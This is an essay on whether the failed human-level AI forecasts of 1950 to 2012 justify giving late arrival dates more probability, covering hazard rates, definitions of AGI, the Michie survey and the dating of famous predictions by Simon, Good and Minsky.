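# Past overoptimism about human-level AI as evidence for a fat right tail in current forecasts

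## The question and the terms it needs

Human-level AI is a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can. Researchers have published dates for its arrival since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed without it. A prediction of when it will arrive is an arrival forecast. A milestone forecast is a prediction about something narrower, such as a benchmark score, and anyone can check it within a few years.

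Forecasters in 2026 still disagree widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected that by some point in 2027 a company would prefer AI researchers to the best human team, barring a deliberate slowdown. The philosopher Toby Ord, in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), thought that AI with transformative effects on the world was likely a decade away. Anyone who holds a forecast like these has to decide what to make of the older ones. The argument for discounting current forecasts goes like this:

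1. Past arrival forecasts were too early.
2. People make current arrival forecasts in much the same way.
3. So current arrival forecasts are probably too early, and late dates deserve more probability than forecasters now give them.

To test the first premise, someone has to collect the old forecasts, including the cautious ones, and allow for selection effects. These are distortions that arise because people make, record or remember some predictions more readily than others. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, named two such effects: optimists about artificial general intelligence (AGI, the industry's usual and looser name for human-level AI) go to work in the field, and predictions that AGI will arrive soon get published more often.

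The recent record complicates the premise further. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters (people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events), AI researchers and the general public had all expected less progress than occurred. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies had expected too much, and only slightly. These results refute the simplest version of the premise, that people who forecast AI always expect too much, but eighteen months of results cannot refute a claim about arrival dates predicted decades in advance.

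Grace doubted the second premise. She counted "failed predictions of the past look like current predictions" among the complaints that seemed weak to her. Yet she found little reasoning behind the predictions in her dataset, and guessed that most were close to gut reactions. Forecasters have since added methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists expert surveys, prediction markets, models of computing power and the extrapolation of measured trends, but adds that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to calibrate them. The premise therefore depends on whether the causes of the early failures still operate. It would be much stronger if forecasters always placed the event 15 to 25 years ahead, but Sarma and colleagues see only limited data for that pattern.

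Even if both premises are true, the conclusion depends on calculating how far seventy years without human-level AI should lower the chance of seeing it soon, and how that correction changes the numbers in an actual forecast. The conclusion also combines two claims. Calling forecasts "too early" suggests moving the predicted date later, but a forecast can put more probability on late dates without moving that date.

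### A later date or a wider spread

A timeline distribution is a set of probabilities spread over possible arrival dates for human-level AI. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Its right tail is the probability on dates much later than the median.

Most published distributions are skewed to the right. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought, Ord reproduced Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo is a well-known proponent of early dates, and his most likely year was 2028 and his median 2030, but the middle 80% of his probability ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own distribution, for transformative AI, had a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus are skewed the same way.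 The combined estimate for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 2030 in late 2026. Some months earlier, forecasters had put a quarter of their probability before late March 2028, half before November 2030 and three quarters before October 2036, so the third quarter of the probability spanned more than twice as many years as the second.

There are two ways to give such a distribution more late probability. A shift moves the whole of it later. A widening spreads it out and can leave the median where it was. Suppose that a forecaster at the end of 2026 regards five dates as equally likely:

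| Forecast | Five equally likely dates | Median | Chance by end of 2034 | Chance after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2028, 2030, 2034, 2042, 2060 | 2034 | 60% | 20% |
| Shifted by ten years | 2038, 2040, 2044, 2052, 2070 | 2044 | 0% | 40% |
| Widened | 2027, 2029, 2034, 2055, 2100 | 2034 | 60% | 40% |

Both corrections double the chance of a date after 2050, but they differ greatly for anyone planning the next eight years. The shift removes all the near-term probability, while the widening keeps all of it and makes the earliest dates slightly earlier.

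The correction that a forecasting record supports depends on the pattern of its errors. If a hundred past forecasts were each about ten years too early, the forecasters had a steady bias, and a ten-year shift would correct it. If fifty were ten years too early and fifty were ten years too late, the average error is zero. A shift would not help, but a forecaster who had claimed to be accurate within three years should widen their forecast range. Errors in forecasts of human-level AI are harder to measure, because an expired forecast gives only a minimum error. If human-level AI still has not arrived at the end of 2026, a forecast of 1985 was at least 41 years too early, but the full error is unknown.

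### How quickly late dates lose probability

The widened forecast in the table has a long right tail, but it ends at 2100. A fat right tail is a stronger claim, that the probability declines slowly as the dates get later. Two more quantities make this claim precise.

The survival function $S(t)$ is the probability that the event has not happened by $t$ years from now. The hazard rate is the chance that it happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet:

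$$h(t) = 1 - \frac{S(t+1)}{S(t)}$$

If the hazard rate is constant, $S(t)$ is an exponential curve. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper on the lifetimes of civilisations, compares this case to a decaying atomic nucleus, which is no more likely to decay after it has lasted a long time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord applies the same model to AI agents working on tasks and notes that doubling the duration squares the survival probability. For example, if there is a 50% chance of no human-level AI after 20 years, there is a 25% chance of none after 40.

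A right tail is fat if it falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In symbols, for every positive number $c$, however small,

$$e^{ct}\,S(t) \to \infty \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The curve $S(t) = 20/(20+t)$ has this property. Set beside an exponential curve with the same 20-year median, it gives these chances that the event has still not happened:

| Years from now | Exponential, $2^{-t/20}$ | Slower curve, $20/(20+t)$ |
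|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 18% | 29% |
| 100 | 3% | 17% |

Two forecasters using these curves could report the same median but differ by a factor of more than five on the probability that the event takes more than a century, because the curves have different hazard rates. The exponential curve's rate stays at 3.4% a year. The slower curve's rate starts at 4.8%, halves to 2.4% after 20 years without the event, and falls to 0.8% after 100. At the 20-year point, the forecaster using the exponential curve therefore still expects a median of 20 more years, while the other expects 40.

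*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives curves of this slower kind from the assumption that a thing's expected remaining lifetime is proportional to its present age. Small departures from this assumption greatly change the probabilities far out in the tail. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* applies one such rule to the journal *Nature*, which was about 123 years old in 1993, and gets a 10% chance that it lasts more than another 1,107 years. If the journal's death rate falls less steeply with age, because its survival also has some time scale of its own, that chance drops to about 0.2%.

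So a fat tail for human-level AI is justified only if there is reason to think the hazard rate falls over time. One reason is that every decade without success is some evidence that the problem is harder than it looked. But the rate could also rise, because later researchers have more money, more computing power and better methods. The exponential curve is the middle case, in which the rate stays constant.

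### Past cases and the case in hand

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to learn from. A forecaster who takes the outside view starts from how often the outcome occurred in that class. Taking the inside view means reasoning about the particular case, its causes and its present state. Todd took the inside view when he argued earlier that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. He named four drivers of progress, including training larger models and using more computation when they answer, and argued that each would keep working through 2028.

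The argument from past overoptimism takes the outside view, with past forecasts of human-level AI as its reference class. That choice is disputable. Grace also wanted to know how reliable predictions of other novel technologies, economic upheaval and disaster had been, and any of these could serve as the class. So could recent milestone forecasts, whose errors point the opposite way by Todd's count. A forecaster who includes both kinds of AI forecast will find errors in both directions, which is a reason to widen the current forecast, while one who includes only the old arrival forecasts will find a reason to shift it later.

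The outside and inside views can lead to different forecasts, as the example of electrification shows. Sarma and colleagues report that productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power, so a forecaster who takes the outside view might expect a similar delay between capable AI and its economic effects. One who takes the inside view might doubt this, because AI reaches its users through software that is already in place, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues think historical analogies are of limited value for forecasting AGI itself, because it has no precedent. That is a fair warning about analogies with other inventions, but it applies less to a reference class of past forecasts, since people have been forecasting AGI for seventy years.

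### Whether the event has already happened

Forecasts of "human-level AI" may not all have been about quite the same event, though. Grace found that the term meant near-perfect human replicas in some predictions and software that could undercut a human worker in others. Forecasters also differed on whether AI had to match human ability at human cost or at any cost. In late 2026, whether human-level AI is still a future event depends on which definition is used.

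On the loosest definition, AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models were already general intelligences, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* in September 2026 that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions.

The disputed definitions are those based on intellectual work. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, said that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 did not meet this definition because, for example, it could not run a profitable vending machine. Stronger models followed, and when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI,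 "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

The evidence for their view is substantial. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. But Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores do not convert neatly into a share of human work, but they make it hard to say with confidence that Astra can do "nearly all" of it.

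Some objections to calling Astra AGI rest on a different standard. Ben Goertzel, who championed AGI when it was unfashionable, told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster. That is close to a description of human-level AI. His other complaint, that it lacks a creative spark, is a claim about something it cannot do. Joscha Bach, another early advocate, wants a system that learns from far less text and computing power than current models use. That is a standard of efficiency, and a machine could fail it and still do all the work people do.

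AI systems clearly have not met the definitions that cover every kind of work. The large researcher surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes tasks such as wiring a house. An older survey used the same initials for a much less demanding standard, machines that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues also asked about the full automation of labour, reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concern feasibility, so neither requires that machines have replaced workers. The median forecasts were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, and the survey team could not explain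 why they were almost seventy years apart when the two sound like nearly the same event.

AI has not met definitions based on its effects either. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably changes economies or security. Ord's threshold for transformative AI concerns the last of these. AI would meet it, for example, if it had doubled the global rate of technological progress or made half of all people permanently unemployable. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic now makes AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. That doubling is limited to one company's progress in one field, so it falls well short of Ord's threshold.

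A forecast about general-purpose language systems therefore has no right tail left to adjust. For a forecast about nearly all intellectual work, a large probability on dates after 2050 requires a very strict reading of "nearly all". The question is still wide open for HLMI, the full automation of labour and transformative AI. Past forecasts also need to be sorted by what they predicted before anyone counts them as failures. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare and tell jokes, but also "grease a car" and "have a fight".

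## Collecting the predictions made from 1950 to 2012

Minsky denied making the prediction that a 1970 Life magazine article attributed to him. The article contains many errors, but people who collect failed predictions still print the words under his name. Before old forecasts can be used as evidence, someone has to check what the forecasters wrote and when. Muehlhauser (2016) did this for many of the best-known forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that wanted to know whether past hype was a reason to discount new forecasts. He often found that later accounts did not match the originals.

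### Turning a text into a prediction

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, suggested how to extract a checkable prediction from a text. The reader looks for a claim that events could prove false, decides what would count as the predicted event, and avoids making the claim stronger or weaker than its author made it. Events cannot disprove a claim that has no deadline or says only that something "may" happen. For an arrival forecast, the reader therefore notes the year it was first made, the event, the deadline, and how sure the forecaster was.

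Small mistakes in collecting a prediction can change whether it counts as correct. In a 1957 talk, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that in ten years most theories in psychology would be computer programs or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs", as the psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from the talk but ends this prediction at "qualitative statements". That version could hardly fail, because any psychological theory in plain words would satisfy it.

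Collections can also get the dates of predictions wrong. Simon made his most famous prediction, that machines would soon be able to do any work that a man can do, in 1960. *Timeline of AI timelines* and Boys Who Cried AI, an unsigned online archive of predictions, both date it to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, and so give it five extra years to come true.

The table lists the main early predictions. The predicted interval is the number of years from the earliest known statement of a prediction to the predicted arrival date.

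| Date | Speaker | Claim | Predicted interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Alan Turing | In about fifty years, an average questioner will have at most a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes | 50 years | Failed (a milestone forecast) |
| 1957 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | A computer will be world chess champion "within ten years" | 10 years | Failed; a computer beat the champion in 1997 (a milestone forecast) |
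| 1957 | Simon and Newell | "In a visible future", machines will handle the same range of problems as the human mind | None given | Too vague to score |
| 1959 | I. J. Good | "A really useful artificial brain" will take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it comes within a century | 13 to 30 years | Range expired in 1989; the century ends in 2059 |
| 1960 | Simon | By about 1980, machines will be technically able to do "any work that a man can do" | 20 years | Failed |
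| 1960 | J. C. R. Licklider | People and computers will do their best thinking together for a period that "may be 10 or 500" years | 15 to 505 years | Still open |
| 1961 | Marvin Minsky | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | A lifetime | Too vague to score |
| 1962 | Good | Machines will bring about an explosive development in science in 1978 | 16 years | Failed |
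| 1963 | Claude Shannon | Machines smarter than people are "a long way in the future", if they ever come | None given | Too vague to score |
| 1965 | Good | An "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century is "more probable than not" | Up to 35 years | Failed |
| 1967 | Minsky | "Within a generation", the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | About 30 years | Failed |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine will arrive "c. 1994 ± 10" | 14 to 34 years | Failed |
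| 1970 | Life magazine, quoting Minsky | A machine with average human intelligence will arrive in "three to eight years" | 3 to 8 years | Disputed quotation; not scored |
| 1977 | John McCarthy | "I believe it'll take five to 500 years" | 5 to 500 years | Still open |

### Turing and Simon

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. If the machine were indistinguishable from the person, the interrogator would be right half the time. Turing (1950) predicted only that the interrogator's accuracy would fall to 70%, so *Timeline of AI timelines* overstates his claim by describing the predicted answers as "indistinguishable from human responses". Armstrong and colleagues describe the prediction once as a 30% pass rate and once, more loosely, as an AI passing the test by 2000.

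Turing also specified that the computer would have a memory of about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes), some 6,000 times that of the Manchester computer of his day. Ordinary computers had that much memory by 2000, but no program of that time could play the game to his standard, so he overestimated what people would be able to do with that hardware. Even a program that met his standard would have been little evidence of human-level AI, because five minutes of conversation covers a small part of intellectual work.

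Simon gave his 1957 talk at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November. It was published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell 1958), so lists give it either date. Besides the predictions about chess and psychology, he said that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics accepted as having aesthetic value. He had some grounds for confidence, since he and his colleagues had written a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems, and another group's program played what he called a "pretty fair game of checkers". He also warned that such successful programs were still very few. The chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten.

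None of those four predictions is about human-level AI. Simon did separately predict that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but he gave no date. Muehlhauser thinks this sounds like a forecast for the next few decades when read beside the others. That is probably what Simon had in mind, but it can't be scored as a deadline he set. The talk also drew heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians, including Richard Bellman, the inventor of dynamic programming.

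Simon's 1960 prediction does have a deadline, but its context affects how to interpret it. He was using the economic principle of comparative advantage to work out which jobs people would hold in 1980. If a machine is ten times as fast as a person at accounts but only twice as fast at digging, it makes sense to give the machine the accounts and the person the digging, even though the machine is better at both. Simon expected people to keep some manual work in rough surroundings, the operation of machinery such as earth-movers, some problem solving without set procedures, and face-to-face services.

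Muehlhauser concluded that Simon may not have been predicting anything like HLMI. The passage on comparative advantage rules out the common view that Simon expected machines to take every job by 1980. But comparative advantage determines who does the work when humans and machines can both do it, so the passage is compatible with the literal claim that machines would be technically capable of doing every job. Machines did not have that capability in 1980, so the prediction failed on that reading too.

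### Good's four forecasts

I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, forecast advanced AI four times in eleven years. In his IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good described a machine good enough to design a better one. He predicted that an "explosion" would follow and that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. That range extends seven years before 1979 and ten years after it.

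The guess also applied only "if it is done during the next 100 years", which Good thought was "odds on", meaning more likely than not. If he meant a 60% chance, then 60% of his probability lay within the century, centred on 1979, and the other 40% lay on dates after 2059 or on it never happening. A forecaster who records only "1979" leaves out this right tail, which may have held almost half of Good's distribution.

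In 1962 Good described engineers working up from a machine with a small lizard's potential for intelligence to a far more expensive one with a human baby's, and then to a "baby Newton" that they could educate and ask to design its successor. He guessed that they would get there in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, and thought that one would more likely than not be built before 2001. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years.

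In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, Good moved his central date 16 years later, so the interval between forecast and predicted arrival grew from 16 years to 24. The 1959 forecast is harder to compare, because a "really useful artificial brain" might fall well short of an ultraintelligent machine. The 1965 statement is consistent with the 1970 one, because it only gave a date by which arrival was more likely than not. Good was right to move his dates later, but even the latest year in his 1970 range, 2004, was too early.

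### Minsky and the Life article

Minsky, who died in 2016, was 33 when he wrote in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people within "our lifetime". Because he wrote "may", the statement isn't a failed prediction, but it shows what he thought possible. In 1967 he went further and wrote that he was "convinced" that few parts of the intellect would lie beyond machines within a generation. Boys Who Cried AI counts a generation as thirty years, which gives a deadline of 1997. A different length would move the deadline by some years, but the prediction would still have failed.

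The Life quotation has a much shorter deadline. It comes from Brad Darrach's article *Meet Shaky, the first electronic person*, about a mobile robot. According to Darrach, Minsky told him "with quiet certitude" that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away, and that it would be a genius within months of reaching that level. Darrach added that other researchers thought this wishful and said they would need fifteen years.

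Muehlhauser gathered the reasons to distrust the article. Two histories of AI report that Minsky denied the quotation when it appeared, and one mentions a long written rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called it "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said Darrach could not have watched the robot make the trips described in the article, because the laboratory was changing computers during the visit and demonstrated nothing.

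Darrach also made mistakes that anyone can check. He misspelled Shakey, the robot's name, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot could travel about the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky's own account is open to doubt. He recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing this range was from 1981, and the range is hard to reconcile with his confidence in 1967. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal either. Minsky probably was an optimist in 1970, but there is no good evidence that he was as optimistic as the quotation suggests. It is fairest to score the 1967 prediction, which he published himself, and leave out both the quotation and the researchers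 who supposedly asked for fifteen years, since they too appear only in Darrach's article.

This has not usually been done. Boys Who Cried AI lists the quotation as a failed prediction by Minsky without mentioning his denial. Armstrong and colleagues cite Darrach's article as their example of a claim that AI was "just around the corner".

### The cautious researchers

Other researchers of the same period expected a longer wait or declined to guess. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider described a partnership in which people would set the goals and computers would do the routine work. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military importance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added, "The 15 may be 10 or 500." His range for when machines could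 do such thinking alone therefore runs from 1975 to 2465.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave no date for human-level AI. At a panel discussion in 1961 he said the computers of the time worked very differently from brains, and that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of machine. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances from some kinds of AI program within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He thought machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future". But he also thought predictions about technology were usually too conservative, because people extrapolate in straight lines while technology grows exponentially.

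Speakers on the same 1961 panel also argued directly about speed. After John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, described the limits of existing programs, McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. (A 2015 Samsung phone runs about 2.9 million times as fast as that computer.) Pierce called these "nice bets" but asked how long everyone would have to wait for the result.

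McCarthy himself sounded different by 1977, when he told a reporter that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs and that he wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He estimated five to 500 years, a range that cannot be proven wrong until 2477. He did not say which parts of that range he thought more likely, so his estimate is consistent with thinking either ten years or four hundred the most likely.

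McCarthy was not always a sceptic. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, and McCarthy said in 2006 that AI had turned out "harder than we thought". Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy began with expectations much like Simon's and Minsky's.

Muehlhauser found no other pessimistic forecasts by early AI scientists, though the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique from outside the field in 1965. But the great majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon human-level AI would come. A count of dated statements therefore leaves out most of the field, including people like Shannon who had a view but gave no year.

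### The 1972 survey

One early source does cover a broad group. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll from the previous year of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. One question asked how many years it would take to produce a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". Michie drew the answers as a graph, and Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, printed them as a table. Muehlhauser gives these shares, which add up to 101% because of rounding:

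| Answer in 1972 | Share of respondents | Implied arrival | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 | Failed |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 | Failed |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 | Not failed |

The largest group, more than four in ten respondents, gave dates that begin after 2022, so their predictions have not yet been proved wrong. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, put the median answer at fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys, whose medians were usually thirty to forty years. Her figure is uncertain because the form seems to have had only about five options, with none between twenty and fifty years. Someone who expected human-level AI in thirty-five years may have had to choose fifty. Even so, AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* concludes that these researchers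 were not substantially more optimistic than modern ones.

Those who chose fifty years may also have come close. If GPT-6 Astra is human-level AI, as its makers suggest, a respondent who meant 2022 was four years too early, and Simon's 1960 prediction was 46 years too early. If it is not, both errors will keep growing until human-level AI arrives.

Sources disagree on how many people answered. Michie's article and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* give 67, but Grace and the AI Impacts comparison of old and new predictions give 63 without explaining the difference. Perhaps four of the 67 skipped this question. With ordinary rounding, the percentages fit neither total, because no whole number of people out of 67 makes 32%, and none out of 63 makes 42%. The safest reading is that the poll covered 67 people and that the number who answered this question is uncertain.

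The famous failures in the table come from four people, Simon, Good, Minsky and Newell (Simon's co-author in 1957), while the survey covers 67. Collections of predictions have not weighted the survey accordingly. Grace noticed that one of them, a later version of the 95-prediction database used by Armstrong and Sotala, seems to include the survey twice by accident, but even two entries give little weight to 67 people.

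Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so the survey gives 67 rough guesses and no timeline distributions. It also came sixteen years after the Dartmouth conference of 1956, usually treated as the start of the field, and researchers had by then seen several deadlines pass. The survey therefore cannot show that most researchers were cautious in 1957 or 1965, but it does show that by 1972 the field as a whole did not share the short timelines that people now associate with it.

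In his own article, Michie wrote that primitive working models of an intelligent system were "not very far off", but he treated the further step to near-human performance as a separate question. He also wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop.

### Few arrival dates after 1973

Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect in the medium term. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions made from 1971 to 1992, and he knew of no survey on the question between 1972 and 2005.

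Predicted arrival dates became scarce even while parts of the field were doing well, though one common explanation is that the money ran out. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review for Britain's Science Research Council, included a section on "Past Disappointments", and the British government later ended support for AI research at all but two universities. The American defence research agency DARPA also cut its AI funding at about this time. However, the historian and AI researcher Nils Nilsson calls the decade from 1975 "boomtimes" and says the promise of applications sustained overall funding. Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT as a student in 1974, found its AI laboratory growing explosively, and the problems seemed harder to him only a few years later.

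Muehlhauser thinks researchers made few forecasts after 1973 because they had learned from their failed ones. The histories he read agree that most researchers had begun to see how difficult the problem was by the mid-1970s. That fits the 1972 survey, but a researcher who gives no date may still expect human-level AI soon. Powell (2023) describes a 1972 conference at Lake Como where McCarthy, Michie and others predicted risks from machine intelligence but called it "too early" to speculate about its effects on society, an excuse Powell considers disingenuous. The scarcity of forecasts after 1973 is weak evidence that researchers had long timelines, and a dataset should not count those years as if they contained forecasts of long timelines.

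The enthusiasm of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that captured how human specialists made decisions in a narrow area, rather than human-level AI. One of them, R1, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Daniel Crevier, who later wrote a history of AI, remembered thinking at the time that broad AI might be many years away while narrow systems were suddenly within reach.

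The collapse that followed the AI boom of the 1980s hurt companies that had sold or bought expert systems, but it was not a second round of failed forecasts of human-level AI, and counting it as one makes the record look worse than it was. There is some evidence for counting it. Japan announced a ten-year plan in 1981 to build "intelligent computers", and Fortune asked in 1982 whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough. But the Japanese plan also covered chip design and human-interface research, and the Fortune article described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. At a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, senior researchers warned against inflated expectations, and their moderator, Drew McDermott, spoke of the danger of an "AI Winter".

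### Forecasts from computing power

The three predictions from the quiet years, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, relied on computer hardware. The method is simple. The forecaster estimates how many operations a second the human brain performs, $B$, and how many a present computer performs, $C$. If computing power doubles every $d$ years, computers will match the brain after

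$$T = d \log_2 \frac{B}{C}$$

years. For example, if the brain is a million times as powerful as a computer and power doubles every eighteen months, the wait is about 30 years. If the estimate for the brain is a thousand times too low, the right answer is about 45. A huge error about the brain therefore moves the date by only fifteen years, which may be why forecasters found the method reassuring. But the formula gives the date on which the hardware would be powerful enough, and it has no term for the time needed to work out how to program it.

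Several writers of the 1990s and 2000s also tied their expectations to the growth of computing. Jeff Hawkins argued from brain science in the same period. Most of the quotations in the next table appear in this form in *Boys Who Cried AI*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 forecast is from *Overly optimistic AI claims*.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Predicted interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
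| 1988 | Hans Moravec | "Computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010" | 22 years | Failed |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge | "Within thirty years", people will have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | 30 years | Date passed; the wording leaves room for dispute |
| 1998 | Nick Bostrom | There is a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the 21st century | Up to 35 years | Still open |
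| 1999 | Ray Kurzweil | By 2019, computers will "routinely pass the Turing Test" | 20 years | Failed |
| 2001 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-improving AI will take off between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010" | 4 to 19 years | Failed |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029 | 24 years | Still open |
| 2005 | Jeff Hawkins | Genuinely intelligent machines will come in "the next few decades"; more than fifteen years would be a surprise | 15 years or more | Fifteen years expired in 2020; the longer period is open |

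Moravec's hardware trend continued roughly as he expected, according to Boys Who Cried AI, but the humanlike abilities did not follow by 2010. The prediction by Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, is harder to score because he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist. Someone who expects such a system in the late 2020s could argue that most of the means were in place by 2023. The archive marks his prediction as wrong, which is fair to how it is usually read but stricter than his wording. The archive also assigns the year 2021 to a 1996 text by Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, although the passage it quotes, about computing speeds doubling faster and faster, contains no year.

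In 1990 Kurzweil correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998; one did in 1997. His date for human-level machine intelligence, 2029, is now three years away. On the current evidence it could turn out to be about right, though in 2005 it might have seemed as overoptimistic as Simon's and Moravec's. If Astra already qualifies, the date was slightly too late. Bostrom's window also runs until 2033. Neither forecast should count as a failure, and a list of failed predictions compiled today will include the short forecasts from these years but not the longer ones.

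Most of the individual forecasts collected so far are from this later period. Of the 65 that Muehlhauser sorted, only 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Those three groups make up about 70% of the collection. The people who assembled it worked with an institute that one of the futurists had co-founded. Muehlhauser suspected that a search among machine-learning researchers would have found rather different dates.

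Poll results from the same years vary widely by audience. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists a median of 2035 for Kruel's interviews and 2040 for a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. In a 2006 poll at AI@50, a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth conference, 82% of respondents expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years or never to arrive.

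## Measuring whether predictions cluster 15 to 25 years ahead

Skeptics of AI forecasts often complain that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. If that were literally true, a new prediction's date would carry almost no information, because the same person would have predicted the same interval in any other year. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the complaint on 95 dated predictions and found that 15 to 25 years was the most common interval. They also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar answers, but that result came from a misread column in their spreadsheet.

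### Reducing each statement to one year

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered the predictions for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 made since 1950. Most gave no date, and some were arguments that computers could never think, for instance because they have no bodies. The other 95 gave some kind of timeline, though very few named a year by which the predictor thought there was an even chance of human-level AI.

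Armstrong converted each of the 95 predictions into a single year. For a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. For a year given with a 50% chance, he used that year. For a survey, he used the median expert's date, so the whole group counted as one entry. For a prediction that dated only partial AI or only superintelligent AI, he used the date unchanged, because the database held few of either kind, in roughly equal numbers.

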